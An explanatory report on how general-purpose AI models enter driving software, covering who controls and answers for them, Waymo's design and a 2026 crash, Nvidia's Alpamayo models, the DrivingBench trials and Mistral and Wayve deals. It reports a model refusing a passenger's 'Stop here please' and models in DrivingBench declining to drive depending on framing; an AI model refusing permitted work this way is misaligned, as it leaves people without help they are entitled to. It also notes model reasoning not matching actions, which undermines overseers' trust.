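# General-purpose AI models in driving software: who controls them and who answers for their safety

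## General-purpose models in driving software and the companies involved

Driving software turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. For a long time engineers built it from many narrow models, each trained for one job, such as finding lane markings or recognising pedestrians. Companies now also build it from large, general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data for many uses before anyone adapts them to driving. Some are closely related to the models behind chatbots. Often one company trains the model and another adapts it, and a third may build the car while a fourth runs the fleet. Each then controls a different part of how the vehicle behaves, and none can vouch for the vehicle's safety alone.

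### One street, four functions

Driving software repeats four functions many times a second. Perception works out what surrounds the vehicle, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar I-Pace operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was heading north at 17 mph through a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in a queue in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it, into the Jaguar's path. The Jaguar braked but struck her near its front right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by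 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The report does not determine the cause.

The perception stage had to identify a pedestrian, and estimate her position and speed, from a small patch of pixels and a few laser returns at the edge of an SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. The prediction stage had to account for the possibility that a running child might carry on, stop or turn back. Waymo says its software computes many possible paths for each road user. The planning stage had to choose between options such as braking in the lane and steering away, and the control stage had to apply the brakes. Waymo puts the speed at contact at under 6 mph and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo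 and the NTSB both give a starting speed of 17 mph, but the NTSB gives no speed at impact.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, said it would examine the wider question of whether the car had exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. To slow down further, the car would have had to allow for a child before one came into view, which is a task for prediction and planning.

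Much of the appeal of general-purpose models comes from what they learn outside driving recordings. The Independent's *How AI is accelerating the self-driving car push amid race with China*, from January 2026, repeats an example that experts often give. They say a human driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow, whereas a self-driving car reacts only once the child appears. A model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures has encountered the connection between balls and children many times, even if the driving recordings contain no such scene. This argument is plausible, but it concerns training data and provides little evidence about whether a particular car brakes earlier.

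How the four functions fit together has changed as well. The older design gives each its own module, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, point to a weakness in it: an error in perception passes down the chain and grows on the way. A vision-language-action model merges the modules. In slightly simplified form, their formula is

a = H(F(x))

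where x is everything that goes in (camera images, laser points, the car's own speed, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection"), F is a large vision-and-language model, and H is a smaller component that converts F's internal result into an action a. The action may be a row of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, in which case a separate controller still does the steering. Or it may be values for steering, throttle and brake directly, and then the model has taken over control too.

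Merging the modules into one model can make a crash harder to investigate. With separate modules, an engineer can look up when the perception module first detected a child, but a merged model may never produce that intermediate output. Hu and colleagues also describe a compromise, the dual-system design, in which the large model supplies slower, high-level guidance and a conventional planner draws the path. Another safeguard is a runtime check, separate software in the vehicle that tests each planned path and can reject it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a reference design in which such a checker can approve the main system's output, reject it or switch to a fallback that minimizes risk. The checker can err by letting a dangerous path through or by braking unnecessarily.

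### From base model to vehicle

A base model is a general-purpose model that has not yet been adapted to driving. Much of the literature calls it a foundation model. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), both of the robotaxi company Zoox, define foundation models as large neural networks that developers pre-train on extensive and diverse data, mostly without human labels. One pre-training method hides patches of an image and has the network fill them in. A program measures the difference between the network's guess and the original, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this across a huge collection of images. These numbers are called weights, and after training they are, for practical purposes, the model.

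Fine-tuning continues the same process on narrower data. A driving-software company takes the existing weights and trains them further on its own recordings, so that a model with broad knowledge of scenes learns to output paths for a car. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch, but it can also change behavior that nobody meant to change.

The resulting model is usually too big and too slow for a vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial language models on 30 spoken driving commands. The fastest took an average of 1.8 seconds from end to end, including speech recognition, and a car at 17 mph travels about 14 metres in that time. The slowest once took 105 seconds. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a voice interface can respond more slowly than a braking system. But a planner that must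 react to a child between parked cars needs an answer in a small fraction of a second, every time.

Distillation is the common remedy. A large teacher model processes many scenes, and a small student model trains to reproduce its outputs. The student learns from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, which carries more information than the top answer alone. Sathyam and Li give the standard quantity that training makes as small as possible:

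L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for outcome i and qᵢ is the student's, and L is zero when the two agree. A setting called the temperature, T, flattens both sets of probabilities before they are compared. In an invented example, the teacher gives 87% to "the child keeps running", 12% to "she stops" and 2% to "she turns back" (rounded). Raising T from 1 to 2 changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the less likely outcomes count for more in the student's training. The student copies the teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct predictions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using large teacher models in this way to train smaller student models that run in the car.

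Whoever holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, copy it, fine-tune it, distil it, and keep one version unchanged for as long as a vehicle stays on the road. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download under a public licence (open weights). Others offer only hosted access, where the customer sends inputs to the developer's or a cloud company's servers and receives outputs, and the host decides when to change or withdraw the model. Even with the weights, a customer has only billions of unlabelled numbers and no account of the training data or the developer's tests.

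### Four parties, sometimes one company

Four roles recur in this subject. The model developer trains the base model. The driving-software company adapts it and builds the driving software. The carmaker builds the vehicle and, in most countries, gets it approved or certifies it. The operator runs a fleet of driverless vehicles day to day.

Jaguar built the car involved in the Santa Monica crash, while Waymo developed the driving system and ran the fleet. NHTSA's document lists Waymo as the "manufacturer" and does not mention Jaguar. The product under investigation is Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, with an estimated 3,067 units. After the impact, a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, carried out the operator's role by calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions to the kerb. Waymo has disclosed that it trained one part of its current foundation model using Gemini,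 a model family developed by its sister company Google. Neither Waymo's account of the crash nor the NTSB's makes clear whether the system in that Jaguar contained any of this.

Other companies divide the roles differently. Tesla makes its own cars and driving software, and in 2025 it began a small robotaxi trial, so it fills at least three of the four roles. The Independent reports that General Motors and Ford have given up their in-house work on fully autonomous vehicles. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the carmaker Lucid, the driving-software company Nuro and the ride-hailing network Uber announced a robotaxi alliance that uses a computing platform from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia is also a model developer, and has released its own driving models for others to adapt.

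It therefore helps to identify who fills each role before asking which company is to blame. A company that fills two roles can share the information needed for safety work between its departments, while two separate companies share only what their contract and goodwill allow.

### Who is driving

How serious a model's mistake is depends on whether a person is supposed to catch it. SAE International is the engineering body whose vocabulary the industry uses. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For most purposes, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the system assists and the human drives. SAE Update (2022) states that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. A driver who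 stops paying attention is still responsible for driving.

A Level 4 system does all the driving, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. No human has to take over, and the system must bring the car to a safe stop when something fails. Waymo classes its system as Level 4. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over on request. China approved two Level 3 cars in December 2025, according to The Independent.

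The automation level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced a system for US city streets that works under driver supervision, so an attentive driver can intervene before a bad plan causes a collision. If the same general-purpose model were used in a driverless taxi, that last check would be gone, and someone would have to show that whatever replaced it worked.

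### A part without a specification

Car-safety practice developed around parts that a carmaker can specify. When a carmaker buys a brake controller, it writes down what the controller must do and how fast, the supplier develops the part by an agreed process, and tests trace back to the written requirements. ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, builds on this practice. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the standard requires written safety requirements for software, verification of each software unit and of the assembled whole, and an explicit justification for any pre-existing component. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) adds that traditional step-by-step development processes poorly accommodate the way machine learning works.

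A base model comes without a specification for driving, and the carmaker does not know how it was developed. Before training, its developer did not specify how soon it must recognise a child half hidden by an SUV. Feakins and colleagues, three of them at the University of York and one at Jaguar Land Rover, say the carmaker has a double burden because it must assure a model that someone else built "upstream" for general use, and must do so within one particular vehicle. Earlier machine-learning parts were also hard to specify, but a carmaker could at least require its supplier to follow good practice from data collection through to testing. With a bought-in general-purpose model, it has little access to technical details and no say over the data.

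In their experiment, when the driver said "Stop here please", one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, replied that it could not assist with that request. A needless refusal is only an irritation in a chatbot, but in a car it means that the vehicle does not stop. No component has failed, and the model's developer has broken no requirement, because none about stopping cars existed. A single refusal by an old model does not show how often this happens, and the researchers do not claim that it does, but it is an example of the kind of gap a specification would have had to close.

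ISO 26262 has provisions for existing components, including arguments based on a good record in earlier use, but these are of limited use for a base model. Millions of conversations without problems are weak evidence of how the model will handle a wet junction at night. Once a driving-software company has fine-tuned and distilled the model, the version in the car is also no longer the one that earned that record. A company that trains its own model from the start avoids some of these problems because it can inspect its own data and training, but it still has to decide what "good enough" means for driving.

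Three other documents supplement ISO 26262. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without any fault, because a system's specification or performance falls short. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, centres on the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

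The documents overlap, and practitioners combine them. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) judge ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and add UL 4600 and a newer ISO document on automated driving. For general-purpose models, the wording of ISO/PAS 8800 matters most. It covers AI elements in the vehicle and their interactions with elements outside it, but not the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. For that development, it can serve only as a reference where no other guidance exists. On a plain reading, it therefore covers the small student model in the car but not the development of the large teacher model, which takes place on a server that the carmaker may never see.

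## Deciding what the model may do in the driving system

A driving-software company has to decide what a general-purpose model will do before choosing one. The same base model could suggest restaurants to passengers, sort recordings of past drives, or choose the car's path. Its mistakes would affect road safety differently in each case, so each use needs its own safeguard.

### Eight possible jobs

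The table orders the jobs by how directly the model's output moves the vehicle.

| Job | How an error reaches the road | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant | It operates the wrong vehicle function or distracts the driver | A fixed list of functions it may operate; the driver |
| Data labeller | The driving model learns from wrong answers | Human checks of the labels; tests of the driving model |
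| Simulator | The driving model practises, or passes tests, in traffic that behaves unrealistically | Comparison with real recordings; road tests |
| Critic of driving logs | A dangerous habit gets a good mark and stays | Human reviewers; crash reports and complaints |
| Teacher of a smaller model | The student copies the teacher's bad paths | Tests of the student; a runtime check in the car |
| Onboard adviser | A wrong or missing hint changes what the planner does | A planner that can overrule the hint; a runtime check |
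| Onboard path planner | The car follows a bad path | A runtime check; at Level 2, the driver |
| Direct controller | A bad steering or speed command takes effect at once | Hard limits on speed and steering; a person with a brake |

The risk depends on how many cars an error reaches, as well as on how directly the model influences driving. A bad hint from an onboard adviser affects one car for a few seconds, while a consistent labelling mistake can reach every car in the fleet with the next software release.

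### The cabin assistant

In June 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to work with Applied Intuition, a California company that sells driving software and development tools to carmakers. Applied Intuition's announcement (2025) covers voice assistants and agents in the vehicle, a closer link between phone and car, and ChatGPT for Applied Intuition staff. It describes no role for OpenAI's models in steering, braking or planning.

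Applied Intuition also builds driving systems, and its later announcements about them suggest that it has not extended the deal to driving. *Advancing Autonomy* (Applied Intuition, 2026) describes a driver-assistance system tuned for Nvidia's in-car computers, with Nvidia's Cosmos models used to add variety in weather, lighting and behaviour to the sensor data. Three months later, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it had taken its own end-to-end driving system to Japan. By early December 2026, no public report had been found of OpenAI's models taking on driving functions under the deal. This is weak evidence, because suppliers do not always announce what goes into a product.

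Even a cabin assistant can affect driving if someone connects it to the wrong functions. *32-year-old 1994 Jeep Cherokee transformed into an AI-controlled car* (Loynds, 2026) describes a hobbyist's Jeep in which ChatGPT or another chatbot can work the wipers and lights. A picture with the article shows ChatGPT turning off the headlights and the engine. These commands are convenient in a garage but dangerous on an unlit road. A carmaker can put a few lines of ordinary software between the assistant and the car to block "headlights off" whenever the car is moving in the dark, even if the assistant has misheard the driver.

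### Why offline jobs are not harmless

The labeller, the simulator, the critic and the teacher all run on servers. Cars don't need their output while driving, so if one of them stops working, cars on the road are unaffected. But they shape what the driving model learns and how engineers judge it.

A label is the answer that a model trains on, such as an outline marked "pedestrian" or a note that the car should have slowed down. Human annotators are slow and expensive, and Nvidia offers a tool that it says cuts the work from months to days. The tool works out each manoeuvre from the recorded path and picks out key moments. It then uses a vision-language model to explain why the car acted as it did, with no human annotation. The user can choose a hosted model or a local Qwen model, so the labels used to train a driving model may come from a model whose developer never had cars in mind.

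Suppose one clip in a thousand shows a child half hidden by a parked car, and the labeller misses the child every time. Its labels are still 99.9% correct, and a reviewer who checks 500 clips at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. But a driving model trained on a million clips labelled this way gets a thousand examples with the same error. The same number of random mistakes would do less damage because they would be spread across all kinds of scenes and wouldn't train the model to make one particular error. Reviewers therefore need to deliberately select rare and dangerous scenes to check.

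Models do make errors that cluster in this way. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, 2025) found that leading models handled basic traffic rules well but were weak on complicated right-of-way questions, variations in traffic signs and spatial layouts. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. A company that uses a model as a labeller still has to find out where its errors fall, which an average score will not show.

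The test may also be at fault. *Are VLMs Ready* (Xie, 2025) reports that a model given no visual information still answered more than 90% of an unbalanced set of driving questions correctly. If the answer to most questions is "going ahead", a model can score well by always giving it. A company that relied on such a score could use a labeller that had learned the question set but little about roads.

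A critic goes through driving logs and marks the drives that went badly, and engineers turn those into training material. It does harm when it fails to mark a bad drive, because drives with good marks receive no further attention. Any critic that scores drives past schools applies some standard for how much caution a school calls for, which is the question NHTSA raised, whether or not anyone at the company chose that standard.

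### Waymo: one model behind the driver, the simulator and the critic

Waymo's published design combines several of these jobs. Sensor data takes two routes through its central model, which Waymo calls the Waymo Foundation Model.

The fast route is the Sensor Fusion Encoder, which combines camera, lidar (laser) and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects with their meanings, as well as embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that carry detail the list leaves out.

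The slower route is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. Waymo's wording leaves unclear whether the model started from Gemini's weights or learned from Gemini's outputs. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is free. The model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

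This is the adviser's role, and the example shows why a missing hint can be harder to catch than a bad path. Driving past the fire involves no collision, so a check only for collisions would pass the path, and no later part of the system would detect that advice was missing.

Both routes lead into the World Decoder. It predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates paths for the car, along with signals that help validate those paths.

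Waymo then adapts the foundation model into three large teacher models, one each for the driver, the simulator and the critic. It distils each teacher into a smaller student. The simulator and critic students have to process hundreds of millions of miles. The driver's student has the same overall structure as the foundation model.

In the car, a separate validation layer checks the paths that the driver's student generates. Waymo says the compact list of objects and road features makes this possible, since ordinary software can test a path against a list of objects but can do little with raw embeddings. The layer would be less separate if it took its objects from the same encoder as the planner, because a child the encoder missed would then be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo's description does not make clear where the layer gets its objects, what tests it applies or how often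 it rejects a path.

Two training loops connect the driver, the simulator and the critic. In the inner loop, the driver practises in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does, a method called reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the critic flags poor driving from real streets, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driver on them. The simulator then tests the retrained driver, and the critic verifies the fix. Waymo says it releases the new version only once its safety framework confirms that there is no unreasonable risk.

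The critic is therefore used at both the start and the end of the outer loop. If it fails to flag some kind of poor driving, that driving never enters the training material, and the final verification is unlikely to expose it. The driver, simulator and critic are also all built from one foundation model, so they may miss the same problems. This risk is an inference from the design. Waymo reports no such failure, and its safety framework may catch problems that the loop misses.

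The simulator also derives from a second general-purpose model. Waymo built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or set the weather and time of day by describing them in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A variant that needs less computation handles longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane.

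This lets the driver practise with events that are nearly impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Their rarity also makes the simulation hard to check, because Waymo presumably has few real lidar recordings to compare it with, whereas it has many of ordinary manoeuvres such as left turns. Mistakes about ordinary behaviour would matter far more. One use Waymo mentions is replaying a drive to see whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. If simulated pedestrians stop at the kerb more reliably than real ones, the answer will be yes too often, and the car will learn to yield less.

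### Alpamayo 2 Super: a teacher too large for the car

Waymo keeps its teacher models in-house, while Nvidia lets other companies download one under a licence that permits commercial use. That model, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), is a vision-language-action model with about 34 billion weights. Nvidia released it on August 4, 2026.

It has two parts, a backbone and an action expert. The backbone has 32 billion weights and comes from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner. It takes in four frames from each of several cameras, the car's recent motion and any text instruction, and it can write out what the car should do and why. The action expert has 2.3 billion weights and turns the backbone's internal result into a path by diffusion, starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. It represents the path internally as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within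 what a car can physically do.

The finished path has 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second, so it covers the next 6.4 seconds. That is about 49 metres of road at 17 mph and about 192 metres at 67 mph.

Nvidia presents the written explanations as a way to inspect decisions, but they are useful only if they match the path. For Alpamayo-R1, the first model in the family, Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. The two evidently did not always match before, and the figure does not show how often they still differ.

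The model as published is too large to run in the car. Nvidia ran it on an H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, using seven cameras and producing one path at a time. Memory use peaked at 72,115 MiB, or about 76 GB. Nvidia's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 GB for everything it runs, and the model's weights alone take up about 68 GB at two bytes each. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, would reduce that to 17 GB, but the model may still be too slow.

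Nvidia therefore describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, and expects a model distilled from them to do the driving. It also lists other uses, including labelling, grading smaller models, passing high-level intentions to a conventional planner and answering passengers' questions. By August 2026 developers had downloaded the family more than 600,000 times, but Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's autonomous vehicle research, cautions against reading downloads as production use. Nvidia expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

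Nvidia's own test results suggest that the choice of model should depend on the job. On a benchmark of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. A labeller or critic doesn't have to respond in time to control a moving car, so the general-purpose model may be the better choice for those jobs.

Path accuracy, by contrast, barely differed between the larger and smaller models. Nvidia measured how far the predicted path lay from the one the recorded car took, counting only the best of six attempts. The 34-billion-weight model was off by 0.911 metres on average and the earlier 10-billion-weight version by 0.916, a difference of half a centimetre. The measure overstates how accurate both would be in use, because a car can drive only one path and the best of six can't be identified in advance.

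A company could also start from a much smaller model. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) compares a driving model with Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of about 4 billion weights. After being adapted to driving, the model scored within one point of Qwen3.5-4B on tests of general knowledge and higher on spatial tests. Several other specialised models gave invalid responses on some of the benchmarks.

### What delay costs

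A car keeps moving while its software is computing. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), it travels 3 metres in each tenth of a second. Nvidia reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests of Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, and a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel just under 3 metres in that time.

Three metres matter most at the end of a stop. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2b

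where v is the speed, t the delay and b the rate at which the brakes slow the car. Take v = 30 metres a second and b = 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. With no delay the car needs 64 metres. If an obstacle lies exactly 64 metres ahead, the car just stops in time. With a delay of a tenth of a second it starts to brake 3 metres later, and it is still travelling at about 6.5 metres a second (23 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

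How much delay is acceptable therefore depends on the model's onboard job. An adviser that takes two seconds to recognise a burning vehicle can still be useful, because the fire is visible from far away and the planner keeps driving. A path planner or direct controller cannot take that long to respond.

### DrivingBench: general-purpose models as direct controllers

In September 2026, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave the last job in the table to models that, as far as they could tell, had no special training for driving (*DrivingBench*, 2026). They fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a comma four, an aftermarket computer that sits on the windscreen and can operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. In an empty car park, they used cones to mark out a 127-metre course with one left turn and two right turns.

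A model could request camera images, stop the car, or send a command that set the steering, the speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car carried out each command while the model generated the next one. A new command replaced the old one, and if none came in time, the car braked. The researchers capped the speed at 3.5 metres a second, and one of them sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

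Each of the four models ran inside a commercial agent application and had up to three attempts in one conversation, so it could learn from earlier mistakes. The researchers measured progress as the furthest point the car reached along the course while staying within 4 metres of the centre line.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay before a driving command | Cost of all attempts |
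|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s | $9.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s | $3.95 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s | $1.05 |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finishing zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, and the run ended at 5 minutes and 22 seconds. The researchers estimate that a person would need well under a minute. On the project's website, Ramabadran and colleagues put the cost of the successful run alone at $7.74, which works out to about $57 a kilometre.

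It is remarkable that an off-the-shelf model could drive the course at all, though it relied heavily on safeguards. There were no collisions, but all ten failed attempts ended when the person in the driver's seat braked because the car had left the course or was heading for a kerb or a planted island.

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Delay also caused trouble, because the car typically rolled about 4 metres between the last image GPT-6 Astra received and the moment its next command took effect. At motorway speed, the car would travel 147 metres during the model's median delay of 4.9 seconds, more than the length of the whole course. The steering added further delay, because from a standstill the wheel typically took 4 seconds to complete most of a turn.

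A correct explanation did not guarantee better driving. After two failures, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would stop using the colour of the cones to judge the lane. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed in the same place. This is a reason for caution about any system whose written reasoning is meant to show that its actions are sound.

Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one trial per model, so the ranking could change if the trials were repeated. The score also depends on how it is defined. With a limit of 3 metres from the centre line instead of 4, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would have scored 17%. The instructions understated how tightly the car could turn, which may have misled all four models. Each model ran in a different application, which may have caused part of the delay.

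During development, some models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, often declined to drive a real car. Whether they drove depended on how the researchers presented the task, and in the final trial all four models drove on every attempt. An onboard system therefore needs a safe response to a missing answer as well as to a wrong one. Results from tests under one set of instructions also may not hold under another.

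### An example project

In an invented example, a driving-software company downloads an open driving model with 34 billion weights, similar to Alpamayo 2 Super. It fine-tunes the model on its own servers, using recordings from the cities where the cars will run, and then distils it into a small planner that can run on the car's computer. Several times a second, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. A runtime check accepts or rejects the path, and a conventional controller turns accepted paths into steering and braking. A carmaker builds the vehicles and an operator runs them as driverless taxis, so four companies are involved, counting the model's developer.

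The large model never runs in a vehicle, but its errors can still reach the vehicle through the student. The runtime check catches them only if they produce a path that it can recognise as dangerous. It can easily recognise a path that runs too close to a parked car, but a path that passes a school slightly too fast, with no child yet in view, is much harder to recognise.

The company writes down one job for each model. The large model is used to train the small one, and the small one proposes paths. If a path arrives late or not at all, the runtime check treats it as rejected and the car falls back to a safe stop. The company also records that any further use of either model requires a new decision. For example, an engineer might later want to use the large model to grade the small one's drives, since it is already on the server and costs little to run. But the large model would probably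 score as correct any mistake the small one had learned from it.

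## Choosing how the driving company gets access to the model

After a driving-software company decides what a model will do, how it gets access to the model determines how much of the later safety work it can carry out. For example, an engineer who wants to repeat a test from last year needs the same model, but if that model ran only on its developer's servers, the developer may have replaced it since.

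### Six arrangements

A driving company can get a model in four ways besides hosted access and open weights. First, the developer can fine-tune the model on its own servers with recordings the customer supplies, and the customer then uses the customised version remotely. Second, the developer can deliver the weights to one customer under a private licence with negotiated conditions. Third, the model can come from another company in the same corporate group. Fourth, a carmaker or operator can license a complete driving system, in which case it may never deal with the base model.

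The table shows who controls what under each arrangement. Freezing a version means keeping it unchanged. Inspecting means examining the model itself, for instance its internal signals while it processes a scene. Auditing means checking the records of how its developer trained and tested it. In the last row, "supplier" means the company that sells the driving system.

| Arrangement | Freeze | Inspect | Retrain | Run in the vehicle | Audit | Withdraw |
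|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer | Developer; the customer sees only inputs and outputs | Developer | Nobody; the car has to call a server | Developer; customer only by contract | Developer |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, on the customer's data | Nobody, unless the developer hands over the result | Developer; the customer knows its own data | Developer |
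| Private licence | Customer, during the term | Customer | Customer, if the licence allows | Customer, if the licence allows | Developer; customer only by contract | Developer, by ending the licence |
| Open weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Developer; others see what it publishes | In practice nobody, after the download |
| Same corporate group | Group management | Group management | Group management | Group management | Group management | Group management |
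| Complete driving system | Supplier; customer may get a right to refuse updates | Supplier; customer only by contract | Supplier | Customer, under the licence | Supplier; customer only by contract | Supplier, by ending the licence or updates |

These entries follow from who holds the weights, but a contract can change many of them. A customer using a hosted model might negotiate a promise that one version will stay available for five years. If the developer breaks that promise, the customer has a legal claim but can't use the model. A customer with its own copy can keep running it during the dispute.

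Having the model's weights helps the driving company least with auditing, because the company can't tell from the weights whether the training data included the scenes it later uses to test the model.

One arrangement can also depend on another. A carmaker may license a complete system from a driving-software company that trains the system with someone else's hosted model. The carmaker then bears part of the risk that the host withdraws the model, although it has no contract with the host and may not know who the host is.

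### Mistral's agreements with Airbus, BMW and Stellantis

Mistral AI, a model developer in Paris, has made agreements with three large manufacturers. Its agreement with Airbus is the clearest public example of a private licence. Airbus (2026) announced in May that it would acquire licences for Mistral's full range of products and could run the models on its own premises, in trusted clouds or wherever else made sense. The agreement also guarantees Airbus access to Mistral's leading researchers and influence over what Mistral builds next. It runs for five years, according to Quartz.

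Influence over Mistral's roadmap could matter for safety work, because a customer could ask Mistral to keep supporting an older version. But Airbus has not explained what influence it has, and influence is not a right to veto Mistral's plans. The published terms also leave open whether Airbus may retrain the models itself, examine Mistral's training records or keep using the weights after five years.

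Quartz lists aircraft and spacecraft among the places where Airbus can deploy the models. Airbus more cautiously says it is "exploring" onboard models for tasks such as automatic object recognition, and does not mention using them to control an aircraft.

BMW's agreement became public on the same day. Fischer's *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation* describes a model trained on BMW's engineering data. BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has accumulated more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results. The model is supposed to make crash analysis faster and more accurate. That work is relevant to how well a car protects people in a crash, but BMW does not mention using the model for any driving function.

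BMW's chief information officer, Franz Decker, spoke of combining the carmaker's datasets with Mistral's "model training capabilities". This suggests that Mistral does the training, so of the three examples, BMW's is the closest to fine-tuning by the developer. The example is uncertain because BMW has not disclosed whose servers the training uses or who holds the finished weights.

Mistral's work with ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines and a major investor in Mistral, shows more clearly how such customisation works. According to RCR Wireless' *Mistral targets industrial AI with Stellantis deal, ASML partnership*, Mistral places its own engineers inside ASML to help fine-tune a Mistral model on ASML's technical data. Mistral earns fees and gains experience and "data insights" for its own base models, within agreed privacy terms. A driving company would have to consider that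 exchange carefully, because its recordings of rare, dangerous scenes are expensive to collect and whatever the developer learns from them could help a competitor.

The third manufacturer, Stellantis, owns Fiat, Jeep, Peugeot and other car brands. Its expanded agreement with Mistral AI begins with sales and after-sales work and extends to engineering. Their earlier work included an in-car assistant, which Mistral AI describes as still under development. For hands-free driving that a person supervises, Stellantis plans to put software from a different company, London-based Wayve, into its own driving platform.

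### Buying a complete driving system from Wayve or PlusAI

In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement for the same Wayve software, called AI Driver. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, reports that it will reach cars within two years and assist drivers from point to point in cities and on motorways. The driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Engineers from both companies have connected the software to Mercedes's hardware, MB.OS operating system and map interfaces. They have tested it on roads in Stuttgart, London and San Francisco, according to ClubAlfa's *Wayve conquista Mercedes*, but the companies have not named a car model, market or exact date.

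Mercedes therefore controls much of what surrounds the driving model, but it is less clear who controls the model itself. The companies have not said publicly whether Mercedes will hold the weights, whether it can audit Wayve's training, or what happens to cars already sold if the agreement ends. Mercedes also invested in Wayve in February 2026, as did Nissan and Stellantis. A shareholder may learn more than an ordinary customer, but a minority stake doesn't include a right to freeze a software version.

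Wayve is the third outside supplier of driving software to Mercedes, after Nvidia and, in China, Momenta. Having several suppliers protects Mercedes better than it protects the owner of any one car. If Wayve stopped supplying updates, Mercedes could put Nvidia's software into new models, but a car built around Wayve's software would need new engineering and perhaps different sensors before it could switch.

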